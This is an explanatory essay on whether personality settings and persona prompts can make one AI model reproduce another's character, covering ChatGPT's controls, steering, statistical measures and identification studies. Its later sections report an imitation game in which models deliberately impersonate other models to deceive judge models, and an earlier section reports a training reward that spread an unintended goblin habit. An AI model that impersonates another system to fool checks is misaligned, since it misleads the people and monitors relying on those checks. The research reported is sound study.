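# Can personality settings reproduce another AI model's character?

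## What do personality settings change, and what would it mean to copy a character?

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next and that writes its replies one small piece at a time. Models differ in both ability and manner, and people who use them daily notice when one flatters and another argues back. A model's character is its stable pattern of tone, values, judgement and conduct across situations, including how these change with the situation. A trait is one named tendency, such as warmth or conscientiousness, that someone can score on a scale.

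Companies give a model its character by training it. More recently, they have also begun to offer users personality settings, which are controls that raise or lower a trait without retraining the model. A setting can be a menu option, a written instruction or a number. Some users have tried to recover a lost character with these settings. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, to which many users had grown attached, from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and older models* presents the newer controls for warmth and enthusiasm as a result of those users' feedback. In such an attempt, the target model is the one whose character the user wants, and the host model is the one the user adjusts to resemble it.

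Copying a model's character with personality settings depends on three claims that are easy to confuse: that a setting can change a trait, that settings can change several traits without disturbing the others, and that the right combination of settings reproduces the target model's behaviour. Establishing either of the first two claims is far from enough to establish the third.

### The controls in ChatGPT

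Komando's *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (2026) describes ChatGPT's Personalization menu as it was in October 2026. The "Base style and tone" list offered Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Below it, users could set four "Characteristics" (warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji) to More, Default or Less. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) date the four characteristics to 19 December 2025 and record no later change to them through October 2026. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) traced them to the outcry when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o in the summer of 2025.

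Seven styles and four three-way switches make 567 combinations. Two of the switches control layout and emoji, so only 63 combinations differ in what most people would call personality.

OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* says users can "keep the same capabilities, but adjust the vibe". According to OpenAI, a base style doesn't change what ChatGPT can do or the safety rules it follows, and it doesn't carry over to an email, résumé or code that the user requests. A saved memory or a custom instruction (a standing note from the user about how ChatGPT should behave) can override the base style.

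In the company's own sample replies, the line between vibe and substance looks less clear than that. Asked for job interview tips, the warmer ChatGPT opens with encouragement and suggests preparing a few strong stories, practising out loud and being curious about the team. The cooler version, which is supposed to be just as long and complete, recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics, neither of which the warmer reply mentions. In the guide to base styles, a user whose message has gone unanswered for an hour asks, "Am I overthinking this?" Friendly, Candid and Professional all say yes, probably. Efficient says that no conclusion is possible without more data. Default reassures the user that such spiralling is normal but gives no verdict. These are illustrations with only one reply per setting, and any model's answers to the same question will vary somewhat. Still, whether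 to tell a worried person that they are overthinking is a matter of judgement as well as tone.

Graham Barlow spent a weekend in December 2025 testing the new controls for TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe*. He told ChatGPT under various settings that Christmas was only a few days away, and found that every change took effect immediately. The range was narrower than the labels suggest. With the Professional style, and warmth and enthusiasm turned down, ChatGPT still congratulated him on any preparations he had made and consoled him in case he had made none. Barlow wanted real sliders instead of three steps, and different personalities for different chats, because he uses ChatGPT for both data analysis and idle talk.

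More and Less are relative to a Default that keeps changing, which makes it even harder to recover an old model. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI rewrote the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant, then ChatGPT's everyday model, to make it more conversational. An update in February made its tone more measured. GPT-5.3 Instant replaced it in March, followed by GPT-5.5 Instant in May (with fewer gratuitous emojis by default) and GPT-6 in October. A user who set warmth to More in December 2025 and left it there has since had several different degrees of warmth. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* says that tone or style may shift with a new model, and directs users to the personality features to deal with it.

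### How a model gets its character, and three ways to change it

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. It can then continue a sermon, a legal brief or a quarrel, but it has no settled voice. Developers train it further by showing it examples of good replies and rewarding the replies they prefer. The assistant's character comes mostly from this later stage. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output.

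Some developers train character directly. *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture in Nathan Lambert's course on the later stages of training, describes the practice as using ordinary training methods for a narrower purpose, which is to shape the manner of the model's language. Its main public example is Anthropic, which introduced character training with its Claude 3 models in 2024. According to Amanda Askell of Anthropic, the researchers write down traits that the model should have. The model then invents questions for which a given trait would matter, writes several answers to each, and ranks them by how well they express the trait. Training favours the highly ranked answers. Humans check the results but do not write the data. Developers also use cruder methods, such as removing stock phrases like "Certainly" from the training examples.

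Developers don't fully control what they put into a model, as ChatGPT's Nerdy style showed. The style, which was on the menu until 17 March 2026, was a written instruction to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor, and OpenAI had also rewarded the model during training for following it well. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the reward happened to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, answers containing these creatures scored higher than answers without them. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, though, the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in replies written without the Nerdy instruction. GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy style, used the words more than its predecessor did. OpenAI thinks the habit spread beyond the condition in which it was rewarded,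 helped by later training on text that the models themselves had written.

There are three ways to change a finished model's character. Lambert ranks prompting lowest in both effect and effort, and training highest.

A persona prompt is a written instruction that tells the model which traits or character to adopt. ChatGPT's base styles evidently use this method, since Nerdy was such a text and the January change was, by its title, an update to the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's first message. Developers who build on OpenAI's models write their own persona prompts. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality* includes one sample that forbids opinions, emotional language, emojis and greetings, and another that tells the model to stay open-minded but not to agree with claims that conflict with the evidence. The guide recommends that a personality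 cover how the agent responds, not what it must do. An instruction about when to disagree with the user goes well beyond how the agent responds, and the same guide describes personality as controlling "decision-making style".

Activation steering works inside the model. While a model processes text it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, in a series of layers. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activations at some layer as the model writes:

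h → h + αv

Here h is the activations at that layer, v is the steering vector, and α is a number the experimenter chooses. The vector is usually the average difference between activations with the trait and without it. This method is the closest of the three to a real slider, because α can take any value, including negative ones, and the weights don't change. It requires access to the model's internals, which ChatGPT's users don't have.

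Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples. It changes the model's weights, so it is no longer a setting, and the new character is present whether or not anyone asks for it. Lambert summarises research he took part in that compared how altered models responded when told to break character. Models given a persona by a prompt dropped it easily, steering worked better on some models than others, and fine-tuned models kept showing their traits. He also prints replies from several fine-tuned versions of one small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to a user who asks where to buy steroids. All of them decline, but the sarcastic version teases the user about becoming the next Schwarzenegger and the poetic one writes about rivers carving stone. In that example, training changed the model's whole manner but not its decision to decline, which is roughly what OpenAI says of its menu.

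### The slider hypothesis

A language model has no single reply to a given input. It draws its reply at random from a probability distribution, so the same question asked twice brings two wordings and occasionally two opinions. Write T(y | x) for the probability that the target model answers the input x with the reply y, where x includes the whole conversation so far. Write Hₛ(y | x) for the same probability in the host model when its traits have the values s = (s₁, s₂, …, sₖ). The slider hypothesis then says:

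for some list of k traits, there are values s such that Hₛ(y | x) = T(y | x) for every input x and every reply y.

The hypothesis requires one combination of values to work for all inputs. If the user may pick new values for every message, the user is supplying part of the character by hand. The list of traits must also be short and fixed in advance. Otherwise, someone could keep adding traits such as "warmth towards bereaved users" and "warmth towards users who have misread a graph" until each situation had its own slider, and the hypothesis would have almost no content.

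Taken literally, the hypothesis is false for nearly every pair of models because their capabilities differ. Suppose the host can solve a geometry problem that the target cannot. If the settings don't change capabilities, as OpenAI says, no setting will make the two models' answers to that problem alike. A version worth testing has to allow some error and cover a specified range of situations. Faithful reproduction therefore means that a specified judge cannot tell the host's behaviour from the target's within that range.

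The two weaker claims are about scores, while the slider hypothesis is about replies. A trait can be moved if some setting changes its average score. Several traits can be moved independently if each setting changes its own trait's score and leaves the other scores unchanged. If changing one trait also changes another trait or an ability, the two are entangled.

Entanglement weakens the slider hypothesis less than one might expect, because a user might still be able to match every score. Suppose a host has one setting for warmth and one for candour, and each extra point of warmth lowers candour by half a point. A user who wants two more points of warmth and the same candour can raise warmth by 2 and candour by 1, which offsets the loss. This works as long as the effects add up in this simple way and both settings have enough range, which a menu with three steps may well not provide. A more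 serious problem is that the host might match every score and still not reproduce the target model.

Suppose we score only warmth, from 0 to 10, with three kinds of user: one who is grieving, one who is wrong about something, and one who has a technical question. Model A is the host and model B is the target.

| Situation | Model A | Model B | Gap | Model A with 2 added | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
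| Grieving user | 8 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| User who is wrong | 8 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Technical question | 8 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 8 | 8 | 2.67 | 10 | 2 |

The models' warmth differs by an average of 2.67 points per situation, but their overall averages are equal, so comparing only those averages would make the copy look perfect. To turn A into B, a setting would have to add 2 points with the grieving user and the technical one, and subtract 4 with the user who is wrong. A setting that adds the same amount everywhere can't do this and can only trade one error for another. Adding 2 reduces the average gap to 2 and makes A match B exactly with the grieving and technical users, but it leaves A six points too warm with the user who is wrong. Someone who tested this copy mainly by talking about a bereavement would probably miss that error and think the copy was very good.

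A more complex dial wouldn't make A's warmth vary between situations either, if it responds only to the model's current warmth. A starts at 8 in all three situations, so the dial would give it the same new score in each. Such a dial could turn B into A, though, by moving every score to 8.

Real settings don't have to act so uniformly, which is the strongest reason to think the hypothesis could be right. A model interprets the instruction "be warmer" in context, so it may add a lot of warmth when replying to someone who is grieving and none to a block of code. OpenAI describes its base styles as working this way. But the host model's judgment determines where the warmth goes, and the target model's judgment about that is part of what the user was trying to copy.

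A user can also write out the conditions, for example by asking the model to be gentle about grief but not about the user's factual mistakes. Since July 2026, paying users have had 5,000 characters for such instructions, up from 1,500. These instructions are a list of rules rather than slider settings, and they cover only the situations the user thought of.

Psychologists had a version of this argument about people. The Big Five, the standard description of human personality, scores each person on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In the 1990s Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued that such scores, which average behaviour across situations, discard something stable. With their colleague Jack Wright, they had observed children at a summer camp and recorded how each behaved when, say, another child teased them or an adult warned them. Two children could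 be about equally aggressive overall, one mostly towards peers who teased and the other mostly towards adults who gave warnings, and such patterns tended to recur over the summer. On this view, a personality consists largely of "if this situation, then that behaviour" patterns. Trait psychologists can fairly answer that averages over many occasions predict other averages quite well, which supports using trait scores to compare people. But this doesn't help someone rebuild a particular person from the scores, which is closer to what the user of a personality menu is trying to do.

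### Four standards of faithfulness

A claim that one model reproduces another's character can mean very different things, depending on the test that the copy has passed.

The least demanding test is a questionnaire. An experimenter asks both models to rate how well each statement in a Big Five inventory describes them, then compares the five resulting scores. The test is easy to run but weak, because it reduces a model's whole behaviour to five numbers and relies on the model's description of itself. Models A and B might both accurately rate themselves as fairly warm and still behave differently.

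Scoring traits in free text gives better evidence, because the judge looks at what the model does. People or another language model read replies to ordinary requests and score each one for traits such as warmth or candour. Lambert describes a test in which experimenters told a model to choose one of two traits and adopt it without saying which. A second model then judged from the reply which trait the first had chosen, and 25,000 such replies yielded a ranking of about 150 traits. Model A passes as model B if the experimenters average the scores over situations, but not if they compare them situation by situation. Judges also see only what they have been asked to look for, so a rating for warmth would never have revealed the goblins.

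A copy meets a higher standard if it can pass as the target in conversation. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) defines this standard with an imitation game between models. A judge talks to a partner that is equally likely to be the target or an imitator, and the imitator passes if the judge is right about which it is with probability at most 1/2 + ε, where ε is a small margin over guessing. The test doesn't require a list of traits beforehand, and the judge can follow up on a suspicion. The result holds only for that judge and that length of conversation, so an imitator may fool a casual user but fail with someone who talked to the target every day for a year.

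The strongest standard does away with the particular judge. It requires the two models' distributions of replies to be nearly the same, and the usual measure of "nearly" is total variation distance. For a given input, let P(y) be the probability that the target gives the reply y, and Q(y) the probability that the host gives it. Then

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|,

where the sum runs over all possible replies. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when the models never give the same reply.

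This number fixes how well any judge can do. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the judge sees a reply from the target or from the host. Whatever the judge's method, it amounts to choosing a set S of replies for which to answer "target", and answering "host" for the rest. (Tossing a coin over doubtful replies cannot improve on the best such set.) The judge is right if the target wrote the reply and it lies in S, or if the host wrote it and it lies outside S. The probability of being right is therefore

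½ P(S) + ½ (1 − Q(S)) = ½ + ½ (P(S) − Q(S)).

The judge maximizes P(S) − Q(S) by putting into S exactly the replies that the target gives more often than the host. Both distributions sum to 1, so the target's total surplus on those replies equals its total shortfall on all the others. Each equals ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, which is TV. So the best possible judge of a single reply is right with probability ½ + TV/2.

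Suppose a user is wrong about something, and we sort the possible replies into three kinds. The target agrees with the user 20% of the time, corrects them gently 50% of the time and corrects them bluntly 30% of the time. The host does these 50%, 40% and 10% of the time. The differences are 30, 10 and 20 points, and TV is half their sum, or 0.3. The best judge guesses "target" for any correction and "host" for any agreement, and is right 65% of the time. A judge who also considers wording can do at least as well, because sorting replies into three kinds discards information.

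If TV is zero for every input, the copy also passes every other test, because questionnaires, ratings and conversations all consist of replies. If TV is small but not zero, a judge who sees more replies can tell the two models apart more reliably. For example, a host might match its target except for one word, which the host uses in 2% of its replies and the target never uses. From a single reply, the best judge is right 51% of the time, barely better than guessing. In a hundred separate replies from the host, the word has about an 87% chance of appearing at least once, so a judge who looks for it is right about 93% of the time. People who miss a withdrawn model have usually read thousands of its replies, so they may notice even small differences in a copy.

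Mitropolsky and colleagues define statistical imitation in these terms and require it to hold for every possible distribution of contexts given to the two models. They call this a very strong requirement and see no good way to test it, because there are infinitely many possible contexts. To get around this, they use the game with a judge, who chooses which contexts to try.

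## Can a prompt make one model pass for another?

A host model must lose its own habits as well as acquire the target's to pass for another model. Sun, Yin and colleagues measured how strong those habits are in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025). They collected 11,000 replies each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 to the same conversational prompts. They trained a neural network classifier to identify which model wrote a reply, using 10,000 replies from each model, and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

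The classifier usually did even better when choosing between only two models. It separated GPT-4o from Claude with 99.3% accuracy, which puts the total variation distance between their replies at at least about 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. The randomness in a model's wording does little to hide these differences. When Sun and colleagues tried to tell apart replies that one small model had written under different sampling settings (which control how often it picks less likely words), accuracy never went above 60%, against 50% for guessing.

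Instructions about length and formatting did little to hide which model wrote a reply. Without them, the classifier identified the right model 96.3% of the time among four smaller models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B). Accuracy fell to 93.0% when Sun and colleagues asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when they asked for plain text with no bold type, lists or other formatting. The models followed both instructions, so their replies did look different. ChatGPT's menu has a similar control for headers and lists, which on this evidence changes a reply's layout but does little to disguise which model wrote it.

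### What gives a model away

To find out what the classifier relied on, Sun and colleagues altered the five chat models' replies in various ways, trained a new classifier on each altered set, and measured how much accuracy remained.

| Change to the replies | What remains | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | 97.1% |
| Remove punctuation and formatting | Words in their order | 95.1% |
| Also shuffle the words | Vocabulary | 88.9% |
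| Shuffle the letters instead | Letter frequencies | 39.1% |
| Keep only the formatting marks | Layout | 73.1% |
| Paraphrase | Content and level of detail | 91.4% |
| Translate into Chinese | Content and level of detail | 91.8% |
| Summarise in one paragraph | Main points | 58.1% |

Shuffling the words destroys grammar and argument but keeps the vocabulary, which was enough to identify the model with 88.9% accuracy. GPT-4o favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". Shuffling the letters destroys the vocabulary too, leaving little more than letter frequencies, which are nearly the same for all the models.

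Paraphrasing and translation replace the words but keep the content. Accuracy stayed above 91% after both, so the models differ in content as well as wording. But a paraphrase also keeps the order of the points and most of the detail. A summary discards much of both, and it lowered accuracy to 58.1%, still almost three times the rate for guessing.

Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, found the same thing in image captions. Their classifier identified which of four models had written each caption with 99.5% accuracy. When they reduced captions from three of the models to keywords, a classifier still identified the source with 92.9% accuracy. Claude tended to mention the lighting, Gemini the camera angle, and GPT-4o the main objects and their layout. A warmth setting seems unlikely to change whether a model mentions the lighting.

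High classifier accuracy rules out an exact copy, but it doesn't establish that the models have very different characters or that a user would care about the differences. A classifier can tell models apart fairly well by their use of the word "certainly", and few people would say that a friend's character had changed because he stopped using it.

Training two models on a third model's text made them far harder to tell apart than instructions had. Sun and colleagues took versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B that had learned only to predict text, and trained both on conversations written by ChatGPT. A classifier could then tell them apart only 59.8% of the time, compared with 96.5% before. In a second experiment, they trained one copy of Qwen2.5 7B on Llama's replies and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time, so the copies evidently picked up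 habits from the text they were trained on. However, the first experiment shows only that two models trained on ChatGPT's text came to resemble each other. It didn't test whether either could pass for ChatGPT.

### Newer models under persona prompts

The five chat models in that study date from 2024. More recent research has found AI writing becoming more uniform, but its developer is still easy to identify. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models by 11 developers, and asked other models who had written each one, without giving them any candidates or samples. For texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right developer 99.8% of the time. Its explanations and those of two other strong detectors described the same house styles: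 GPT models hedge and write aphorisms, Claude models have a dry wit and end quietly, and Gemini models pile up adjectives and clichés.

Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only 10.7% of all the texts, and for just one of the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same developer. How often a detector named the exact model depended mainly on how long that model had been public, so these mistakes may reflect unfamiliarity with newer models more than likeness between models. They are therefore weak evidence that a new GPT model resembles an old one beyond their shared house style.

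A few short answers can be enough to identify the exact model, if there are earlier samples to compare them with. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked 94 models to name a sound, a poet, a villain and so on, in one word each, and recorded how often each model gave each answer. Forty new answers then identified the model 92.5% of the time. Most models give the same popular answers, but each also has a few unusual ones that it keeps repeating, such as "petrichor" where the others give "lavender".

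Parikh also tested a persona prompt by having fourteen of the models answer 31 of the questions again after the instruction "You are Ava, a friendly assistant." Identification fell from 98% to 86% with two answers to each question, and from 100% to 91% with four. Most of that drop came from having any system prompt at all, since the bland "You are a helpful assistant." lowered identification to 89% and 94%. Adding Ava's name and friendliness lowered it by only another three points.

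The Ava persona has little detail, and one-word answers give a model little room to express it. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, used much more detailed personas. They built a simulated social network in which five open models of similar size wrote posts and comments under 43 personas. Each persona came from a real account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and its prompt contained the account's name, self-description and up to five earlier posts. The researchers rotated the personas among the models so that different models wrote as the same character.

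From a single post or comment, a simple classifier based on word frequencies identified the model 92% of the time, and 90% of the time for personas that were absent from its training data. It identified the persona 33% of the time. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because guessing would be right one time in five for the model and only one time in 43 for the persona. The models clearly did take on their roles. But when Roytburg and Ippolito averaged the texts for each combination of model and persona and looked for the most similar other combination, it was the same model playing someone else in 92% of cases. (The comparison is somewhat tilted, since each combination has 42 others that share its model and only four that share its persona. Still, a random choice would share the model only about 20% of the time.)

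The difference also affected how other agents responded. In networks with four models, the model behind an account explained 31.7% of the variation in how many comments its posts received, while the persona explained 5.6%. Posts by gpt-oss-20b received far more comments than posts by Magistral-Small, whichever personas they were assigned.

A judge's familiarity with the models' writing also affects how well it can tell them apart. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large the same role as analysts of political statements, then asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 which of the four had written each analysis. It was right 70% of the time, and 99.6% of the time after seeing ten labelled examples from each model.

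Prompts can still clearly affect a model's output. In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of system prompt explained 24.4% of the variation in output across 288,000 responses from four families of models. They wanted to detect copied system prompts, but adding one sentence asking for a formal tone could defeat their method on some tasks. On a task with short, structured answers, the method's score dropped from 0.978 to 0.547, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

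### When one model impersonates another

The persona prompts in these studies gave the models roles, but not the goal of passing for another model. A model with that goal might hide its habits better. Mitropolsky and colleagues tested this by running their imitation game with nine models that were prominent in April 2026.

In the basic version, called the Generalized Turing Test, the judge is a fresh instance of the target model. The imitator is told which model to impersonate, as closely as possible, and that an instance of that model will question it. The judge is told to find out whether its partner is the same model as itself. It can ask anything for up to 40 turns, and then answers 1 for "same" or 0 for "different". The judge's probability of being right, p, is the average of the share of genuine partners it accepts and the share of imitators it rejects. An imitator passes if p is close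 to ½.

Mitropolsky and colleagues ran 2,160 games. They ran 40 for each pairing among Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 25 for every other pairing, including those in which a weaker model judged itself. A model's fooling score is the share of its impersonations that each of the other eight models accepted, averaged across the eight. Its distinguishing score is the average of p when it is the judge.

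| Model | Fooling | Distinguishing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.727 | 0.810 | 0.769 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.721 | 0.772 | 0.747 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.907 | 0.550 | 0.729 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.708 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.745 | 0.568 | 0.656 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.565 | 0.578 | 0.571 |
| Mistral Large | 0.495 | 0.448 | 0.471 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.454 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.380 | 0.510 | 0.445 |

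GPT-5.4 passed for other models about nine times in ten, and four more models did so over 70% of the time. The prompt did little more than name the model to imitate.

Part of the explanation is that many of the judges were poor. Ministral 8B, the smallest model in the group, passed for other models 38% of the time. Opus caught it in all 25 attempts and Gemini in 24 of 25, but Qwen3 32B accepted it in 24 of 25. Because the score averages over eight judges, Qwen's errors alone account for nearly a third of it. As judges, four of the nine models were right between 51% and 57% of the time, barely better than chance, and Mistral Large did worse.

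GPT-5.4 had the opposite weakness, answering "different" to nearly everyone. It rejected Gemini in 36 of 38 games and Opus in 39 of 40, but these high rates are not good evidence of detection because it also rejected itself in 32 of 39. Against Gemini, its p is ½ × 0.18 + ½ × 0.95, or about 0.56. By the formal definition, Gemini came close to passing as GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 rejected it 95% of the time.

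Other research suggests this is a common problem. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that models could not reliably recognise their own text and tended to attribute text to GPT or Claude, apparently because they associated good writing with those names. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier experiments with mixed results. Some models recognised their own text more often than chance, but in one study models picked whichever answer they rated best.

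This objection does not undermine one result. Opus was a competent judge, since it recognised itself in 39 of 40 games and caught Ministral and Qwen almost every time. Yet it accepted GPT-5.4 as another Opus in all 40 games. When the same instructions were reworded, it caught GPT-5.4 in 3 of 20 games, so the imitation was very good but not flawless. This is the best evidence in the study that a prompt alone can make one model pass for another, at least in a conversation of this kind.

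Mitropolsky and colleagues also tried a variant in which the judge doesn't have to be the model being impersonated, with ten games for each combination. GPT-5.4 impersonated three other models in front of each of four judges. DeepSeek accepted it 87% of the time, Qwen 85% and Opus 66%, while Gemini never did. A fooling score therefore means little unless the judge is named. Gemini's result doesn't prove that it could detect every impersonation, because a judge that rejected everyone would also have an acceptance rate of zero.

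### More questions, and a meeting with the target

In the basic game, the judge decides when it has heard enough, and no conversation went beyond ten rounds. Opus caught Gemini in 22 of 40 such games, or 55%. Mitropolsky and colleagues then fixed the number of rounds in advance, from one to eight. Opus caught Gemini 40% of the time after one round and 90% of the time after three or more. With the roles reversed, Gemini's detection of Opus rose from 20% to between 70% and 80% by three to five rounds. Longer conversations helped only capable judges, while Ministral kept accepting Gemini however many questions it could ask.

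Opus therefore seems to have often stopped too early when left to itself. A user who returns to a copy every day gets far more rounds, but may not look for differences as deliberately as Opus did.

An able model may fail simply because it has never interacted with its target. Mitropolsky and colleagues prove this with an extreme case, a target whose instances all share a secret password and ask each other for it. General ability would not supply the password, but an imitator that could talk to the target first could learn it by asking. The researchers therefore ran another 945 games in which the imitator could question a specimen, a separate instance of the target, before facing the judge.

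After this, Opus could essentially no longer tell Gemini's impersonation from the real Opus. In a further experiment that fixed the number of questions to the specimen, the impersonation succeeded every time with one question or more. A user could do the equivalent by showing the host some of the target's real replies rather than only describing its manner.

Meeting the target didn't help every imitator. Across all judges, Gemini's fooling score rose from 0.727 to 0.785, but Opus's fell from 0.721 to 0.690 and Ministral's from 0.380 to 0.188. Even Gemini got worse at impersonating Mistral Large. The researchers read ten transcripts from pairings where the meeting had made the imitation worse, and repeatedly found that the imitator had reduced the target to a checklist, a slogan or a caricature. For example, if the target jokes in one reply out of ten, the imitator might note that it jokes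 and then joke in every reply, which is too often and probably on the wrong occasions. Trait settings can lead to the same mistake, because they also specify that a model is playful but not when.

The samples are small. For 22 successes in 40 games, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 69%. Most pairings in the specimen games had only ten trials, and even ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true rate of 72%. The experiments with a fixed number of rounds covered only five pairings. The improvement from 40% to 90% is large enough to take seriously, but the samples are too small to support much of a conclusion about smaller differences, such as the one between four rounds and five.

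### What the judges asked about

Mitropolsky and colleagues sorted the judges' questions in 2,817 games. In 88.5% of them, the judge asked at least once about identity, style, formatting, rules or the partner's view of itself. In 62.6%, it asked about mathematics, logic, science, code or facts. In only 7.2% did it ask questions of the second type alone. In ordinary Turing tests, where human judges try to tell a person from a machine, the judges use logic or mathematics in only about 3% of conversations.

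In one game, Opus asked its partner whether it was performing "Claude-ness" more than usual. The partner, Gemini, admitted that it was and said Opus had caught it playing "the tragic AI". Opus found this suspiciously well judged but then accepted it as genuine. In another game, Opus was impersonating Gemini and had nearly given up when the judge asked for a haiku about its true identity. Opus ended the haiku with the line "Claude beneath the veil."

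To see how much depended on style, the researchers told some judges to ignore tone, formatting, favourite phrases and anything the partner claimed about itself, and to set at least one task in a subject such as mathematics, coding or planning. Opus's detection of Gemini fell from 55% to 4%, and its detection of Qwen fell from 96% to 28%. It still detected Ministral 96% of the time, presumably because Ministral couldn't do the tasks well enough. When the instructions also called for the hardest questions the judge could check, detection rose again to 20% for Gemini and 60% for Qwen. As a judge, Gemini depended less on style. Its detection of Opus fell from 58% to 36%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

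The judges who had to ignore style were testing ability. They weren't instructed to find out how the partner would treat a grieving user, or whether it would hold its ground with someone who was wrong. Two models can both solve an equation and still differ in those situations. Opus's failure to tell the two models apart shows that they were similarly capable on the tasks it chose, but their values and judgement went largely unexamined. The result therefore doesn't establish that style was most of what separated Opus from Gemini, or that a good stylistic imitation is nearly a complete one.

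The imitators in these games also had much more information than a menu of traits provides. All nine models had been public for at least six weeks, so an imitator could use whatever it had learned about its target in training, and naming the target in the prompt was enough for it to do so. It could adjust its vocabulary, humour and opinions together, and change them from one question to the next. A ChatGPT user can write the same kind of request as a custom instruction, but setting warmth and enthusiasm to More conveys almost none of this. Even with the full instruction, Gemini's imitation of Opus usually failed by the third round of questions unless it had encountered an Opus first.

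## Do persona prompts reach behaviour, reasoning and ability, or only tone?

Trait settings name a trait and a level, such as "extremely talkative", but don't specify how the model should behave as a result. The model might describe itself as talkative, or write in a chattier tone, without changing any of its decisions.

### Setting a trait and measuring the result

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, developed a method of trait prompting that later researchers have reused. They used 104 pairs of opposite adjectives to mark the low and high ends of the Big Five traits, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion. Qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" gave each trait nine levels. They then gave the model a description built from these words and had it rate how well statements such as "I value cooperation over competition"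 described it. The main questionnaire had 300 statements and a second one had 44. They presented each statement separately so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

The researchers first checked whether the scores measured anything. They gave the questionnaires to 18 models, 1,250 times each, varying the wording of the questions and a short biography that the model had to adopt. One check was Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether the answers to statements about the same trait rise and fall together:

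α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ²/σ²)

Here k is the number of statements, σᵢ² is the variance of the answers to statement i, and σ² is the variance of the total score. If the answers vary independently, the variance of the total is the sum of their variances, and α is 0. If they rise and fall together, the total varies much more, and α approaches 1. PaLM 62B, a model trained only to predict text, had alphas between −0.55 and 0.67. A version of the same model trained further to follow instructions averaged in the mid to high 0.90s.

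Scores on the two questionnaires also correlated only in models with this further training. The average correlation was about zero for the three Llama 2 models without it, between 0.59 and 0.82 for their chat versions, and 0.90 for GPT-4o.

The scores responded well to the adjectives. In eleven of the twelve models that the researchers tried to adjust, the prompted level and the resulting score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80, where 1 would mean that every higher level produced a higher score. The size of the effect varied more. Scores run from 1 to 5, so going from the lowest setting to the highest can change a score by at most 4 points. The average change was 3.67 points for Flan-PaLM 540B and only 0.78 for Mistral 7B Instruct. The prompts had less effect on every model when they set all five traits to extremes at once. For example, Flan-PaLM 8B's agreeableness score moved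 by 1.75 points when the prompt set only that trait and by 0.64 when it also set the other four.

So a prompt can change a trait score, at least on a questionnaire, but not equally well for every model and trait. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025) also found internally consistent answers, but none of the models it tested could produce both high and low levels of every trait. Claude did best on openness and conscientiousness, and Mixtral on agreeableness and neuroticism. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) notes that scores also shift with paraphrasing, the order of the statements and the preceding conversation. Researchers can avoid the last two effects by presenting each statement alone, but in ordinary use the model's answers follow earlier conversation.

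Because one questionnaire can't validate another, Serapio-García and colleagues had four of the models write social media posts under the same trait descriptions. A separate program then estimated personality from the text. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.67 with the questionnaire scores, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. Flan-PaLM 540B often used words like "hate", "depressed" and "nervous" when neuroticism was set to its highest level, and "happy" and "relaxing" when it was set to its lowest.

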